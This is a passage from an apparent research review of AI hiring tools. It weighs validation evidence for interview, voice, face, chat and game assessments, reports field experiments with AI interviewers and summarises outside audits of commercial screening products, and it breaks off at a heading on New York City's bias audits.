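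The ratings may explain much of the difference between the two studies. The ratings that Wang and colleagues used included speaking skills, which nobody can judge properly from a transcript. They also tried the system on 101 hotel employees in southern China. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with managers' ratings of the answers, but only about ten of the employees were in the test set.

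The system's observations about voice and video were also less reliable than those about text. Two people checked 870 of its written observations against the recordings and found full support for 90% of those about the text, 77% of those about the video and 75% of those about the voice. About one in ten video observations had no support.

Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, trained models to predict measures of general mental ability and verbal ability, as well as observers' impressions of intellect. Words predicted these best, and adding voice or face data did not improve the prediction. They concluded that tools should assess cognitive ability from words alone. But the evidence for the word-based scores was mixed, partly because models meant to measure different abilities picked up much the same behavior.

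*Better job application systems* (2025) argues that tools should learn from labels based on validated measures instead of possibly biased ratings. It demonstrates this with a prototype that estimates general mental ability from recorded interviews. A test score is a better label than an impression, but an employer that wants an applicant's test score could give the test itself.

None of these comparisons used job performance as the label. They show that voices and faces help a model reproduce how outgoing or well-spoken a person seems to an observer. They don't show whether such people do the job better, and for many jobs there is little reason to expect that they do. Liff and colleagues note that adding the face may also make a model less fair, citing earlier research in which nonverbal behavior increased the gaps between groups.

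### The dispute over reading emotion

Some software infers emotions from the facial movements it measures. This approach draws on a theory, associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, that a few basic emotions, such as fear and anger, have characteristic expressions shared across cultures. If the theory is right, a program can detect an emotion by detecting the corresponding combination of movements.

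Critics reply that the link between facial expressions and emotions is too weak to use for judging individuals. People scowl when they concentrate and smile when they are embarrassed, and the situation strongly affects what they show. Hickman and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others that raises such concerns, and give the example of an interviewee who feels stressed but is under social pressure to look calm. They therefore gave their personality models the raw facial movements and left out the emotion labels that software can attach to them.

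This only partly avoids the problem. In all three samples, stretched lips together with parted lips lowered the score for emotional stability, although with little weight. Hickman and colleagues noted that stretched lips are associated with fear, and suggested that the combination shows tension or negative emotion. They had kept emotional readings out of the data but used one to explain the result. Emotional stability was also the trait their models measured least consistently.

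The studies of recorded interviews can't settle the dispute because their labels record observers' impressions of applicants. If software and observers agree that an applicant looks anxious, both may be wrong about what the applicant feels. Even a correct reading would not show that the anxiety is a lasting trait or affects the work, since the applicant may be nervous only because they badly need the job.

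Zhang and colleagues included one model originally built to represent emotion in speech. Its average error in predicting personality ratings was 0.206, hardly better than predicting the average score for everyone. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2021) argues more broadly that most emotion-detecting software is built without regard for the established science of psychological measurement.

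### Personality from still photographs

Software that analyzes a photograph has only appearance to work with, because a photograph contains no answers, voice or movement. Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues suggest that appearance and personality are slightly linked, but even if they are, a model can find that link without detecting personality.

Gender is the clearest example. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, it accounted for about 13% of the variation in people's own questionnaire scores for emotionality, a trait that includes anxiety and sentimentality. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36. HireVue's researchers report that software can identify gender from a still image with 99% accuracy. A program that recognized only gender would therefore seem to predict emotionality from photographs about as well as many real personality tools predict what they are meant to predict.

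One check is to calculate the correlation between the model's scores and the questionnaire results separately for men and women of similar age. If the correlation disappears, the model was only applying a stereotype about age or sex. The same check could be repeated for glasses, makeup and photo quality, which people choose and which may reflect something about them, but which are easy to change. Even a correlation that remained would not show that the model predicts job performance.

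### When the transcript is wrong

Most of the stronger results above depend on transcripts, and speech recognizers make more mistakes with some speakers than with others. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*. They took two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, transcribed once by humans and four times by software, and trained and tested scoring models on each version of the transcripts.

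The researchers compared second-language speakers of English with other speakers, people of color with White people, and men with women. The commercial services' accuracy differed significantly in nearly all of these comparisons, by amounts that varied with the service. But the errors did not noticeably distort the interview scores. The gaps between groups' average scores hardly changed, and the models' scores matched the labels about equally well for each group.

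Errors in a transcript pass into the features, but they don't necessarily change the score much. For example, if a model counts words and long words, neither count changes when the speech recognizer writes "costumer" for "customer". In a 900-word interview, most errors are of this kind or cancel out. Models trained on imperfect transcripts can also learn to put less weight on words that the recognizer often gets wrong.

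In older figures from Amazon, its speech recognizer got 11% of words wrong for American accents, 18% for Indian accents and 21% for Chinese accents. Recognizers have improved since. Asian participants who had grown up mostly in non-English-speaking countries scored 0.56 standard deviations below White participants when psychologists scored the recordings, and 0.68 below when a computer scored the transcripts. Most of the gap was therefore present without any software, and transcription can explain at most the remaining 0.12.

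The 2025 result is reassuring about group averages, but averages can hide individual cases. Errors are less likely to cancel out in a short answer, and one wrong word may reverse its meaning, as when "didn't" is dropped from "I didn't shout". Race is also only a rough stand-in for dialect. Many Black Americans do not speak African American English, so an average for all Black interviewees may understate the errors for those who do.

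The comparisons did not include disability, so the finding may not apply to disabled applicants. A model can adjust to errors that are common in its training data, but a deaf speaker or a person with a severe stutter may be the only such speaker in the sample. If the recognizer got half the words wrong in such an applicant's 225-word answer, the transcript would contain more than 110 errors, and the score would reflect the recognizer's guesses. The complaint against Intuit and HireVue raised this concern. An employer can guard against the problem by having a person listen whenever the recognizer reports low confidence. Liu and colleagues found that such confidence scores identified recordings with poor sound.

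### Chats

A typed chat avoids transcription errors and doesn't use the applicant's face or voice, but people type much less than they say. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* describes a chatbot that asks applicants about their past behavior and infers personality from the replies. Replies that were short or lacked detail limited the accuracy of the scores. An applicant answering on a phone during a bus ride might therefore get a less accurate score than someone with the same personality answering at a desk.

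The same study found some support for the idea that chat scores help predict work-related outcomes beyond what a personality questionnaire already predicts. This was especially true of scores from large language models working "zero-shot", meaning with instructions but no scored examples to learn from. Improving on an existing test's predictions is a demanding standard, and more relevant to employers than agreement with the questionnaire. The evidence is tentative, however, and one chatbot's results may not hold for another that asks different questions.

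Zero-shot scoring looks less promising on transcripts of spoken interviews. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the average error was 0.638 for GPT-4 and 0.769 for DeepSeek-R1, about three times the error from giving everyone the average score. Part of this error may come from leniency. Rating everybody 0.7 points too high adds 0.49 to a model's squared error, even if the model ranks the applicants perfectly.

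Wang and colleagues compared the order in which GPT-4o and human raters placed interviewees, so leniency can't explain their results. On the public dataset, GPT-4o's zero-shot scores had a rank correlation of −0.42 with the human ratings, meaning it tended to place the better-rated people lower. On the hotel interviews, the correlation was 0.33. A model with no ability to judge interviews would have a correlation near zero, so −0.42 suggests a systematic error, such as the model interpreting the rating scales differently from the raters.

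All three models are old by late-2026 standards, and their successors may do much better. The results still matter to anyone buying a chatbot or AI interviewer, because they show that the same model can work on one set of interviews and fail on the next. A vendor that switches to a newer language model changes its scoring rule, so the old validation figures no longer apply.

### Games

The word "game" covers very different tests. HireVue describes a range from animated ability tests to immersive games. Much of what psychologists know about ability tests should apply to a number puzzle with cartoon graphics, but a game used to infer caution from how someone inflates a balloon needs its own evidence.

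Vendors of cognitive games usually start by comparing them with an established test, as HireVue did. If a game correlates with the test at 0.7 and the test correlates with job performance at 0.3, the formula from the beginning of this section gives a correlation of 0.21 between the game and performance, provided the game predicts performance only through the ability that it and the test both measure. The remaining differences in players' scores may reflect how used they are to games, how good their screen is or how steady their hands are. One of these might matter in some jobs, but a vendor would have to show it.

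A game can also be useless for some players despite a high overall correlation. If ten of the 500 players in a validation study had a condition that slowed their hands, and their scores were pure noise as a result, the correlation would fall only from 0.70 to about 0.69. To detect the problem, the vendor has to recruit enough disabled players to analyze separately, or compare timed and untimed versions of the game.

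Retesting raises two problems. If players' scores change at random from one day to the next, an employer is partly selecting on luck, as with the personality scores above. If nearly everyone improves with practice, their ranking may barely change, so the retest correlation stays high, but newcomers are at a disadvantage against people who have played before. If one earlier attempt adds a quarter of a standard deviation, for example, a player who would have beaten 50% of first-time players beats 60% of them. Since many employers may use the same vendor's games, applicants who have been looking for work longest could have the most practice. A vendor should report both the retest correlation and the average gain.

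Evidence on job performance raises the same difficulty for games as for interviews. A stronger study than Pymetrics's comparison of current staff would have applicants play the games before anyone is hired, withhold the scores from the people who decide whom to hire, and compare the scores with job performance a year later. The managers who rate that performance should not know the scores either, because the scores could influence their ratings.

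### The evidence by data type

The table lists the studies from the strongest evidence about work to the weakest. A dagger marks studies by staff of the company that built the tool.

| Data | What researchers compared scores with | Main results | Evidence about work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of spoken answers | Trained raters and job performance | About 0.7 with raters; 0.24 with performance in Liff and colleagues† and 0.12 in Liu and colleagues† | Direct but modest |
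| Cognitive games | Established ability tests | HireVue† fits its games to such tests | Indirect, through the tests they imitate |
| Typed chats | Questionnaires and work-related outcomes | Some prediction beyond questionnaires in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* | Early and tentative |
| Voice | Observers' ratings and ability measures | Useful mainly for extraversion and speaking skills; no gain for mental ability in Hickman and colleagues | Weak |
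| Facial movements | Observers' ratings and ability measures | Little gain over words in Zhang and colleagues, more in Wang and colleagues | Weak |
| Emotions read from faces | Mostly observers' impressions | Psychologists dispute the basic link | Very weak |
| Still photographs | Personality questionnaires | Small links that gender or age may explain | Very weak |

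## Field experiments and applicants' responses

Validation studies don't show whether using a tool gets an employer better staff than it would have hired without it. To find that out, researchers can randomly assign real applicants to different hiring procedures. With enough applicants, the groups start out alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the procedure.

### An AI interviewer for call-center jobs

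The largest such trial took place in the Philippines, where the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions hires customer-service staff for American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025). They had preregistered the design as *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025).

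The AI, named Anna, interviewed people by phone. It first told them that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a language and analytical test. Whether the AI or a person had conducted the interview, a human recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results and decided whether to offer a job. The trial therefore tested the use of software to collect information, not to judge it. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded for their review established that software can safely make the final hiring decision.

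| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applications, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still in the job a month later. These figures count everyone assigned to the AI, including those whose interviews went wrong. The software failed in 7% of the AI interviews that had transcripts, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with an AI.

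The gain in retention came from more people starting work. Of those who started, 82% in each group were still employed a month later. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, reports 6% higher retention among people who had started work. In the paper, that figure applies to people who had accepted an offer, more than a quarter of whom never started.

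A month is a short time to judge a hire, even in an industry with very high turnover. In the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian became PSG's Chief AI Economist, an unpaid advisory post.

### What the AI interviewer found out

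Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because it gathered more useful information. Recruiters and the AI worked from the same guide, with up to 14 topics. The AI covered at least ten of them in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter for recruiters. Applicants' answers to the AI also had more of the features associated with job offers in the human interviews, such as back-and-forth.

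Part of the difference in topics may simply be due to how often interviews ended early. Recruiters cut short about 25% of their interviews because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the job, compared with about 7% for the AI. A recruiter who stops after two questions may already know enough to reject the applicant. Jabarian and Henkel classed 42% of the AI's interviews and 39% of the recruiters' as comprehensive, a much smaller difference.

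The recruiters' behavior also doesn't fit well with the idea that AI interviews provide better information. In the walk-in centers, where recruiters had to log a score for each interview, they rated the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own but relied on those ratings less. An interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of an offer after a human interview, and a 7-point higher chance after an AI one. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the language test.

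Recruiters may have trusted their own impressions more. When a human did the interview, the same recruiter later made the decision, but applicants interviewed by the AI went to a recruiter who had never spoken to them. The trial therefore changed both who asked the questions and whether the person deciding had spoken to the applicant. AI interviews also happened sooner, which matters when applicants are talking to several recruitment firms at once. The result is good evidence that the whole procedure worked, but weaker evidence that it worked because of the extra information.

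### Adding an interview report to a résumé

Aka and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the vendor micro1, isolated the value of the information more cleanly. The latest version of their paper describes two experiments. For one, they advertised four technical jobs, including data engineer, and invited all 4,323 applicants to micro1's AI interview. The 1,108 who completed it entered the experiment.

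Aka and colleagues randomly divided these people between two sets of recruiters. Both sets saw each applicant's résumé and a score for how well it matched the job. One set also saw the AI's interview report, which included skill ratings and a score from automated monitoring for cheating. The recruiters picked finalists, and a hiring manager interviewed them without knowing which recruiters had picked whom. Everyone in the experiment had finished the AI interview, so differences between people who finish and those who give up can't explain the result.

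Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. But the sample was only 140 finalists, including 32 who didn't turn up and were counted as failures. The gap of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 points.

The report seems to have helped because the leading applicants' résumé scores were too close together to help much in choosing between them. No score was above 96.5, and finalists chosen without the report averaged 92. Recruiters who had the report chose people with lower résumé scores and better skill ratings.

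Passing another interview doesn't show that someone will do the job well. Both interviews may reward people who talk fluently about engineering, and Aka and colleagues have no data on how anyone performed after being hired. They also regard their results as the upper end of what an AI interview can deliver, because both experiments covered junior technical jobs, where résumés are least informative. They trained models on micro1's past data to predict who would pass the final interview. Adding the AI's ratings raised the chance that a model ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one from 62% to 79% for junior jobs, and from 78% to 86% for other jobs.

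The other experiment tested the AI interview as part of a normal hiring process. Aka and colleagues randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior web-development job either to ordinary screening or to an AI interview first. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. Nineteen finalists from the AI-interview group passed, compared with 12 from the ordinary-screening group. When the researchers randomly shuffled the finalists between the groups, a gap at least that large appeared about 15% of the time, so this result alone would not be convincing.

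### Inflated résumés and a cheating score

The web-development experiment also measured résumé inflation. Of the roughly 6,400 people who finished the AI interview, 21% had listed at least one of the three required skills on their résumé but got the AI's lowest grade for it, "Not Familiar". For 7.5%, this was true of all three skills. Aka and colleagues found almost the same overall rate, 21.6%, among 720 of micro1's past candidates.

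The AI gives that grade to people who answer no question about the skill correctly. An independent developer read 60 of the transcripts, agreed with the AI on 96% of the skills, and was stricter than the AI about the rest. The AI is therefore unlikely to have invented failures, although nobody can tell from a transcript whether someone had lied, had forgotten a language they once used, or had frozen. The developer also judged only whether an applicant had shown any skill at all, not whether "Mid-level" was a fairer grade than "Junior".

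micro1's software labeled applicants as having passed only if they reached Mid-level in all three technical skills and in soft skills, and had two years' experience and a monitoring score of at least 70%. Only 287 people met all the conditions. An applicant rated "Senior" for everything would not have passed with a monitoring score of 69%. Recruiters could ignore the label, but they concentrated on people who had it.

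The developer's check doesn't support the monitoring score, because a transcript doesn't show whether someone off camera was supplying the answers. To justify the threshold, micro1 would have to show how many people lost their pass because of it and how many of them had cheated.

### Who drops out

Three-quarters of the people invited to micro1's interview in the web-development experiment never completed it. Recruiters could still have shortlisted them but in practice didn't consider them, so not finishing amounted to rejection. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours on AI interviews for every hour recruiters saved.

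In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared dropout under different kinds of interview. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. In the control group, where applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% continued. Of those invited to a live video call, 68% took part, and of those assigned a recorded interview, 40% completed it.

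Clicking a link is much easier than answering five questions, so some of the drop from 85% to 40% must be due to the extra effort. Effort explains less of the gap between live and recorded interviews, although that comparison is less precise because only 94 people got the live invitation. In a follow-up study, 606 people who said they would apply for such jobs expected both interviews to take about the same time and effort. They considered the recorded one less fair and thought the employer had invited more competitors to it.

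The share of applicants who dropped out was six percentage points higher when they were invited to record video than when they were invited to record only sound. Completion was three points lower among applicants told that an AI, rather than people, would score their answers, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Women and men were equally likely to continue in the control group, but women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. Women also dropped out slightly more often at micro1. Among the quarter of applicants with the best résumé scores, 89% continued in the control group and 40% completed a recorded interview. These figures are close to those for all applicants, so an employer can't assume that the people who drop out are the ones it would have rejected.

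Completing the interview may instead show how badly someone wants a new job. Five months after the web-development experiment, 21% of the people who had finished micro1's interview and failed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had never finished it.

Dropout changes the data a tool collects as well as the number of applicants. Recordings come only from people willing to make them, so a model trained on them has no data on everyone else. A bias check on the same data can also miss a disparity. If 42% of men and 37% of women complete a recorded interview and the tool passes half of each group, the impact ratio (women's pass rate divided by men's) is 1. Among everyone invited, however, 21% of men and 18.5% of women pass, a ratio of 0.88.

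### When applicants can choose

In the Philippine trial, 78% of applicants who made a choice picked the AI interviewer. Convenience was probably a large part of the reason, since they could do the AI interview straight away. The procedure may also have nudged them towards the AI. If applicants didn't reply to the invitation, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted.

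The applicants who chose the AI interviewer scored slightly lower on the language and analytical tests than those who chose a recruiter. An employer that lets applicants choose and then compares the two groups could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the interviewer.

Jabarian and Henkel also surveyed applicants afterwards. People assigned to the AI were about as likely to recommend the firm as people assigned to a recruiter, though they found the conversation less natural. About 3% of them reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% after human interviews. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and the 6% is about 20 people.

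### What jobseekers say they accept

British jobseekers seem to accept some kinds of automation more readily than others. The *ADM in Recruitment Summary Report* (2025) describes online focus groups that the research agency Revealing Reality held for the ICO with 33 adults who had applied for a job in the previous three months. According to the ICO, people were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs but "particularly wary" of tools that rely more on profiling, such as online behavioral assessments. Moss (2025) reported in *Job seekers crave transparency for ADM in recruitment* that people wanted to know when and how employers automate decisions and what data employers use.

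The research had 33 participants, so it can show how jobseekers reason but not how common each view is. Participants generally knew little about how automated decisions work. They often assumed that a decision was either entirely human or entirely automated, according to the agency's web summary, *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment*.

### Performing for a machine

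Applicants who don't know how a tool scores them have to guess which answers score well. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI is assessing them, because they believe AI gives particular weight to analytical qualities. A nurse, for example, might describe reorganizing the ward's schedule instead of calming a frightened patient. The recording and transcript would be accurate, but the nurse would have given a human interviewer a different answer.

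If everyone changed their answers to the same degree, the ranking would stay the same. People probably change them by different amounts, depending on what they believe about AI, so the score partly measures those beliefs. Suppose a score would normally correlate with job performance at 0.24, the average in HireVue's study. Suppose also that guesses about the AI shift people's scores up or down, and that these shifts have a standard deviation half that of the original scores and are unrelated to those scores or to performance. The correlation then falls to 0.24 ÷ √(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.21. That is a small loss for the employer, but an applicant in the middle of the ranking whose guess lowers their score by half a standard deviation would then rank below about two-thirds of applicants.

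A vendor can make the problem worse by training its model on people who thought a human would judge them, then using it on applicants who know an AI will. Telling applicants about the AI is fairer but may change what they say, so a vendor should test its tool on people who have been told the same thing as real applicants. The Philippine results may not carry over to AI scoring, because Anna assured applicants that a human would decide.

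An interviewer's appearance can also affect applicants. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) gave 215 people a simulated job interview with a lifelike avatar, which was Black or White and male or female, and then sent them all the same rejection. People whose race differed from the avatar's perceived more ethnic bias. People who shared only the avatar's race or only its gender thought the process was less fair than people who shared both or neither, a pattern that simple favoritism toward one's own group doesn't easily explain. Before the rejection, trust in the interviewer was high in every group.

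Participants weren't applying for a real job, and a feeling of bias doesn't show that the software treated anyone differently. But participants also looked more at the avatar's face when its race differed from theirs, according to webcam eye tracking. If a tool used gaze to judge confidence or detect cheating, it could penalize applicants for eye movements caused by the employer's choice of avatar.

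### Faces and voices remain untested

None of these trials shows that measuring faces or voices, rather than considering what people say, improved hiring. In the Philippines, recruiters could listen to the recordings no matter who had asked the questions. micro1's skill ratings came from transcripts and code, and recruiters rarely opened the videos. Its monitoring score may have drawn on more than words, but recruiters saw it together with the skill ratings, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

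The commercial tool that Avery and colleagues tested also scored only transcripts, while four professional recruiters watched or listened to the same interviews before rating them. When Avery and colleagues considered both sets of ratings together, an AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7-percentage-point higher chance of having a new job or role on LinkedIn a year later, compared with about 1 point for the recruiters' scores. The AI's scores still explained only about 2% of the variation in that outcome. Finding a new job also doesn't show that someone does it well, and people who interview well may simply get hired more often.

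The recruiters heard applicants' voices and in many cases saw their faces, but they still predicted less than software that used only the words. This doesn't prove that the faces and voices misled the recruiters, since their ratings also varied with the time of day and their scores for later answers stayed very close to their score for the first.

In a direct test, researchers would record every interview in the same way and randomly vary whether the score shown to recruiters includes facial or vocal features. They would then follow the people hired and measure their work. The trial would probably have to be very large, because facial and vocal data improved so little on the words alone in most of the validation studies.

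## Audits of commercial tools

Researchers, journalists and hired auditors have tested a number of hiring tools, but the data available to them limited what they could conclude. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors need at least "black-box" access, meaning they can choose a system's inputs and observe its outputs. With that access, auditors can attribute a result to the system without relying on the company's description of it. But Cen and Alur add that such tests can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

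### Personality scores from résumés and profiles

Humantic AI and Crystal inferred applicants' personalities from résumés and LinkedIn profiles, and neither company published its training data. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested both tools through ordinary subscriptions, bought for about $3,000. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they used them to score documents from 94 graduate students at New York University.

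The auditors tested whether a person's score stayed much the same when only things irrelevant to the job changed, the kind of check that Sloane and colleagues had proposed. They did not address the long-running debate over whether personality tests belong in hiring. They scored pairs of inputs that differed, as far as possible, in one respect, and required a correlation of at least 0.90 between the two sets of scores, a common minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

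The table gives the correlations for the least and most stable traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé's file format | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| A LinkedIn profile instead of a résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| A LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| The same résumé, about a month later | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| The same person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

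Rhea and colleagues found that Crystal could score the same résumé differently depending on its file format. Two students got a "steadiness" score of around 30 for plain text and around 60 for a PDF, while two others saw roughly the reverse. The software may have extracted the text from PDFs in a different order, but the researchers couldn't inspect it to check.

The LinkedIn comparisons are harder to interpret because a profile and a résumé contain different text, and people may rewrite a profile within eight months. Different scores would not be a fault if the software only described the text, but both vendors claimed to describe the person who wrote it, and both let employers rank people scored from résumés against people scored from LinkedIn. The Humantic AI figures in that row also come from only the 27 students whose original résumés did not mention LinkedIn.

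Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither tool was a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. Their method can justify rejecting a tool but not approving one, because even a tool that scored applicants by surname length would pass every test in the table.

All the students studied technical subjects at one university, and the researchers left out cases where a tool failed to produce a profile. They also did not test the "job fit" scores that employers could use to rank applicants, because they didn't know how employers set the ideal profile or the pass mark.

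### The LinkedIn data behind a blank résumé

In the same tests, Rhea and colleagues noticed that when a résumé contained a LinkedIn address, Humantic AI often returned the same personality profile as it did for the LinkedIn page. To investigate, they used their own accounts to submit documents containing both a LinkedIn address and an email address, then submitted PDFs that were blank except for the email address. For these PDFs, Humantic AI returned the personality scores it had computed before, along with a name, a photograph and job details from LinkedIn.

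Humantic AI permanently linked email addresses to LinkedIn pages. In one case, it linked a student's page to the email address of a referee listed on the student's résumé. If that referee later applied for a job through the tool, the employer would presumably see the student's personality profile.

The scores for the LinkedIn profile also changed after the researchers submitted a linked résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". The company offered an opt-out form, but after the researchers filled it in, the existing profiles remained and the tool kept producing new ones.

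The researchers could identify the extra data because the output included a photograph and job details that were not in the document. If Humantic AI had used LinkedIn without displaying anything from it, they would have seen only unexplained changes in scores.

A week into the tests, Humantic AI noticed the audit and offered to collaborate. Rhea and colleagues declined in order to stay independent, and so gave up possible access to the model and its data. They had no reason to think the company changed its software in response, but couldn't rule it out. Their results describe both products only as they were in 2020 and 2021.

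### Glasses and bookshelves

The Bavarian broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested Retorio with several hundred video clips and found that a bookshelf made a test subject seem more conscientious. *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), the broadcaster's guide to investigating algorithms, explains how its journalists made the clips. In one set, an actress answered interview questions in different outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. For the other, video producers digitally altered recordings of a diverse group of people.

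The altered recordings are the stronger evidence. An actress can't repeat a performance exactly, so a small change in her score might come from her delivery. When an editor replaces only the wall behind a speaker, the voice, words and expressions stay the same, so any consistent change in the score must come from the new wall. The journalists could therefore show that the room affected the software's personality scores, but not which score was closer to the truth or whether any real applicant had lost a job because of this effect.

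Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger responded that he did not know the details of the test and that the software was "an assisting tool", not an automatic filter. His reply addresses how employers should use the score but doesn't explain why a bookshelf should affect it.

Retorio now mainly sells training for sales staff, who practice on simulated customers while software analyzes their facial expressions, tone and eye contact. It may not have left hiring entirely, since in March 2025 it still described employers using its software to pre-screen video applications.

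### A job interview in German

In 2021 the reporter Hilke Schellmann, who also worked on the audit of Humantic AI and Crystal, tested two interview tools by applying for a made-up office job. One of them, Curious Thing, rated her English 8.5 out of 9 after a normal phone interview in English. She then repeated the interview, but answered every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics. According to MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, the tool rated her English 6 out of 9, and gave her the same score when she tried again.

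She read the same German text to MyInterview, a video tool. It produced a personality assessment and rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the people the reporters had asked to apply. MyInterview also gave employers transcripts, and hers was English gibberish, with phrases such as "mesons the first half gamma their Fortunes".

The reporters could tell from the transcript that the speech recognizer had failed, but not how the tool had inferred personality traits. It could have analyzed the gibberish as if it were meaningful, or ignored the words. A psychologist working with MyInterview told them that the algorithm had inferred the traits from the speaker's voice. Fred Oswald, an organizational psychologist at Rice University, said that intonation is not a reliable guide to personality.

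The test shows that neither tool had a working check that the applicant was speaking English before scoring the answer. It can't yield an error rate, because it used one speaker and an answer no real applicant would give. Curious Thing's co-founder Han Xu said nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result "extremely valuable". But vendors can't anticipate every strange recording, so they need a way to withhold a score when a recording makes no sense.

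Curious Thing moved from recruitment to customer service calls in 2021, according to *AI that gets customers talking* in Inside Small Business. MyInterview joined the recruitment software company Radancy in September 2025, as its chief executive announced in *myInterview Joins Radancy* (Gillman, 2025). Radancy still offers the video interviews and AI screening, but the German test is not evidence about the current version.

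### Identical applications in 2026

The most recent outside tests mostly concerned résumés. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International opened free trial accounts with two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and repeatedly applied for identical jobs with identical résumés. According to the group's *Humanless Resources*, one résumé for a legal job scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 on Talenteria, so with a pass mark of 6 the same person could be accepted or rejected.

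Privacy International also took 16 of Talenteria's AI video interviews, using scripted answers. Scores for the legal job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. The interviews were less alike than the résumés, because the AI asked different follow-up questions. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that the testers answered every follow-up by saying it was a great question and they would have to get back to the interviewer. In some sessions the AI also repeated a question or stalled until prompted.

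The spread in scores could therefore come from the conversation, the delivery or the scoring model. To separate them, someone would have to score one stored recording many times, which an employer or vendor could easily do. The distinction matters less to an applicant, who gets one interview and is affected by all three.

Talenteria (2026) replied that it had since replaced OpenAI's GPT-4-generation models with GPT-5 ones, updated its interview software and let recruiters override match scores. It also pointed out that human reviewers can weigh the same résumé differently, but an employer that buys software for its consistency will want to know how much of that variation remains. Manatal did not respond.

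### Audits with the vendor's help

A vendor can give auditors access that subscribers don't get, but it also has a say in what they examine. Pymetrics, which assesses job applicants with games, paid for an audit by computer scientists at Northeastern University. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports the results, and Pymetrics employees were among its co-authors.

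Pymetrics and the auditors agreed on a list of questions about bias. The auditors checked whether Pymetrics's code correctly tested models against the four-fifths rule, and whether the models used race or gender directly. They also checked whether anyone could get around the tests, how the company guarded against mistakes or tampering by staff, and whether the assumptions behind the tests were sound. Pymetrics supplied source code, documentation and data. The auditors concluded that the company had implemented its bias tests as it claimed.

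Someone testing the games from outside might find a gap between groups by simulating a thousand players, but could not tell whether Pymetrics had checked for such gaps before releasing a model.

The audit did not cover whether the games measure anything useful to an employer. Critics objected to Pymetrics paying for its own audit and helping to write the paper. Wilson and colleagues disclosed the funding and argued that audits have to be practical and constructive as well as independent, or companies will have little reason to take part. This is a reasonable defense of a narrow audit, as long as nobody presents the audit as broader than it was. Another assessment company, Harver, bought Pymetrics in 2022, so the audit covers code from before the sale.

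HireVue commissioned a review from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm. ORCAA's report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), covered HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career jobs. ORCAA asked which groups had a stake in the tool and what might go wrong for each, working mainly from interviews and HireVue's own documents. In its announcement, HireVue quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

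Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected in Fast Company in 2021 that it did not support such a general claim. It covered one use of the product and left out the predictions of job performance and the facial analysis, which had drawn most of the criticism. HireVue had by then dropped facial analysis from new assessments. ORCAA generally answers complaints about scope by saying that an audit has to concern a particular use, because the same algorithm can be fair in one setting and harmful in another. But the result then applies only to that use, which HireVue's announcement didn't make clear to a casual reader.

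Both reviews mainly concerned bias, as did most earlier audits of hiring software that Rhea and colleagues surveyed. Rhea and colleagues also cite a warning in ORCAA's report that a tool's failures to return a score may be biased too. An auditor who receives only finished scores would miss those failures.

### New York City's bias audits

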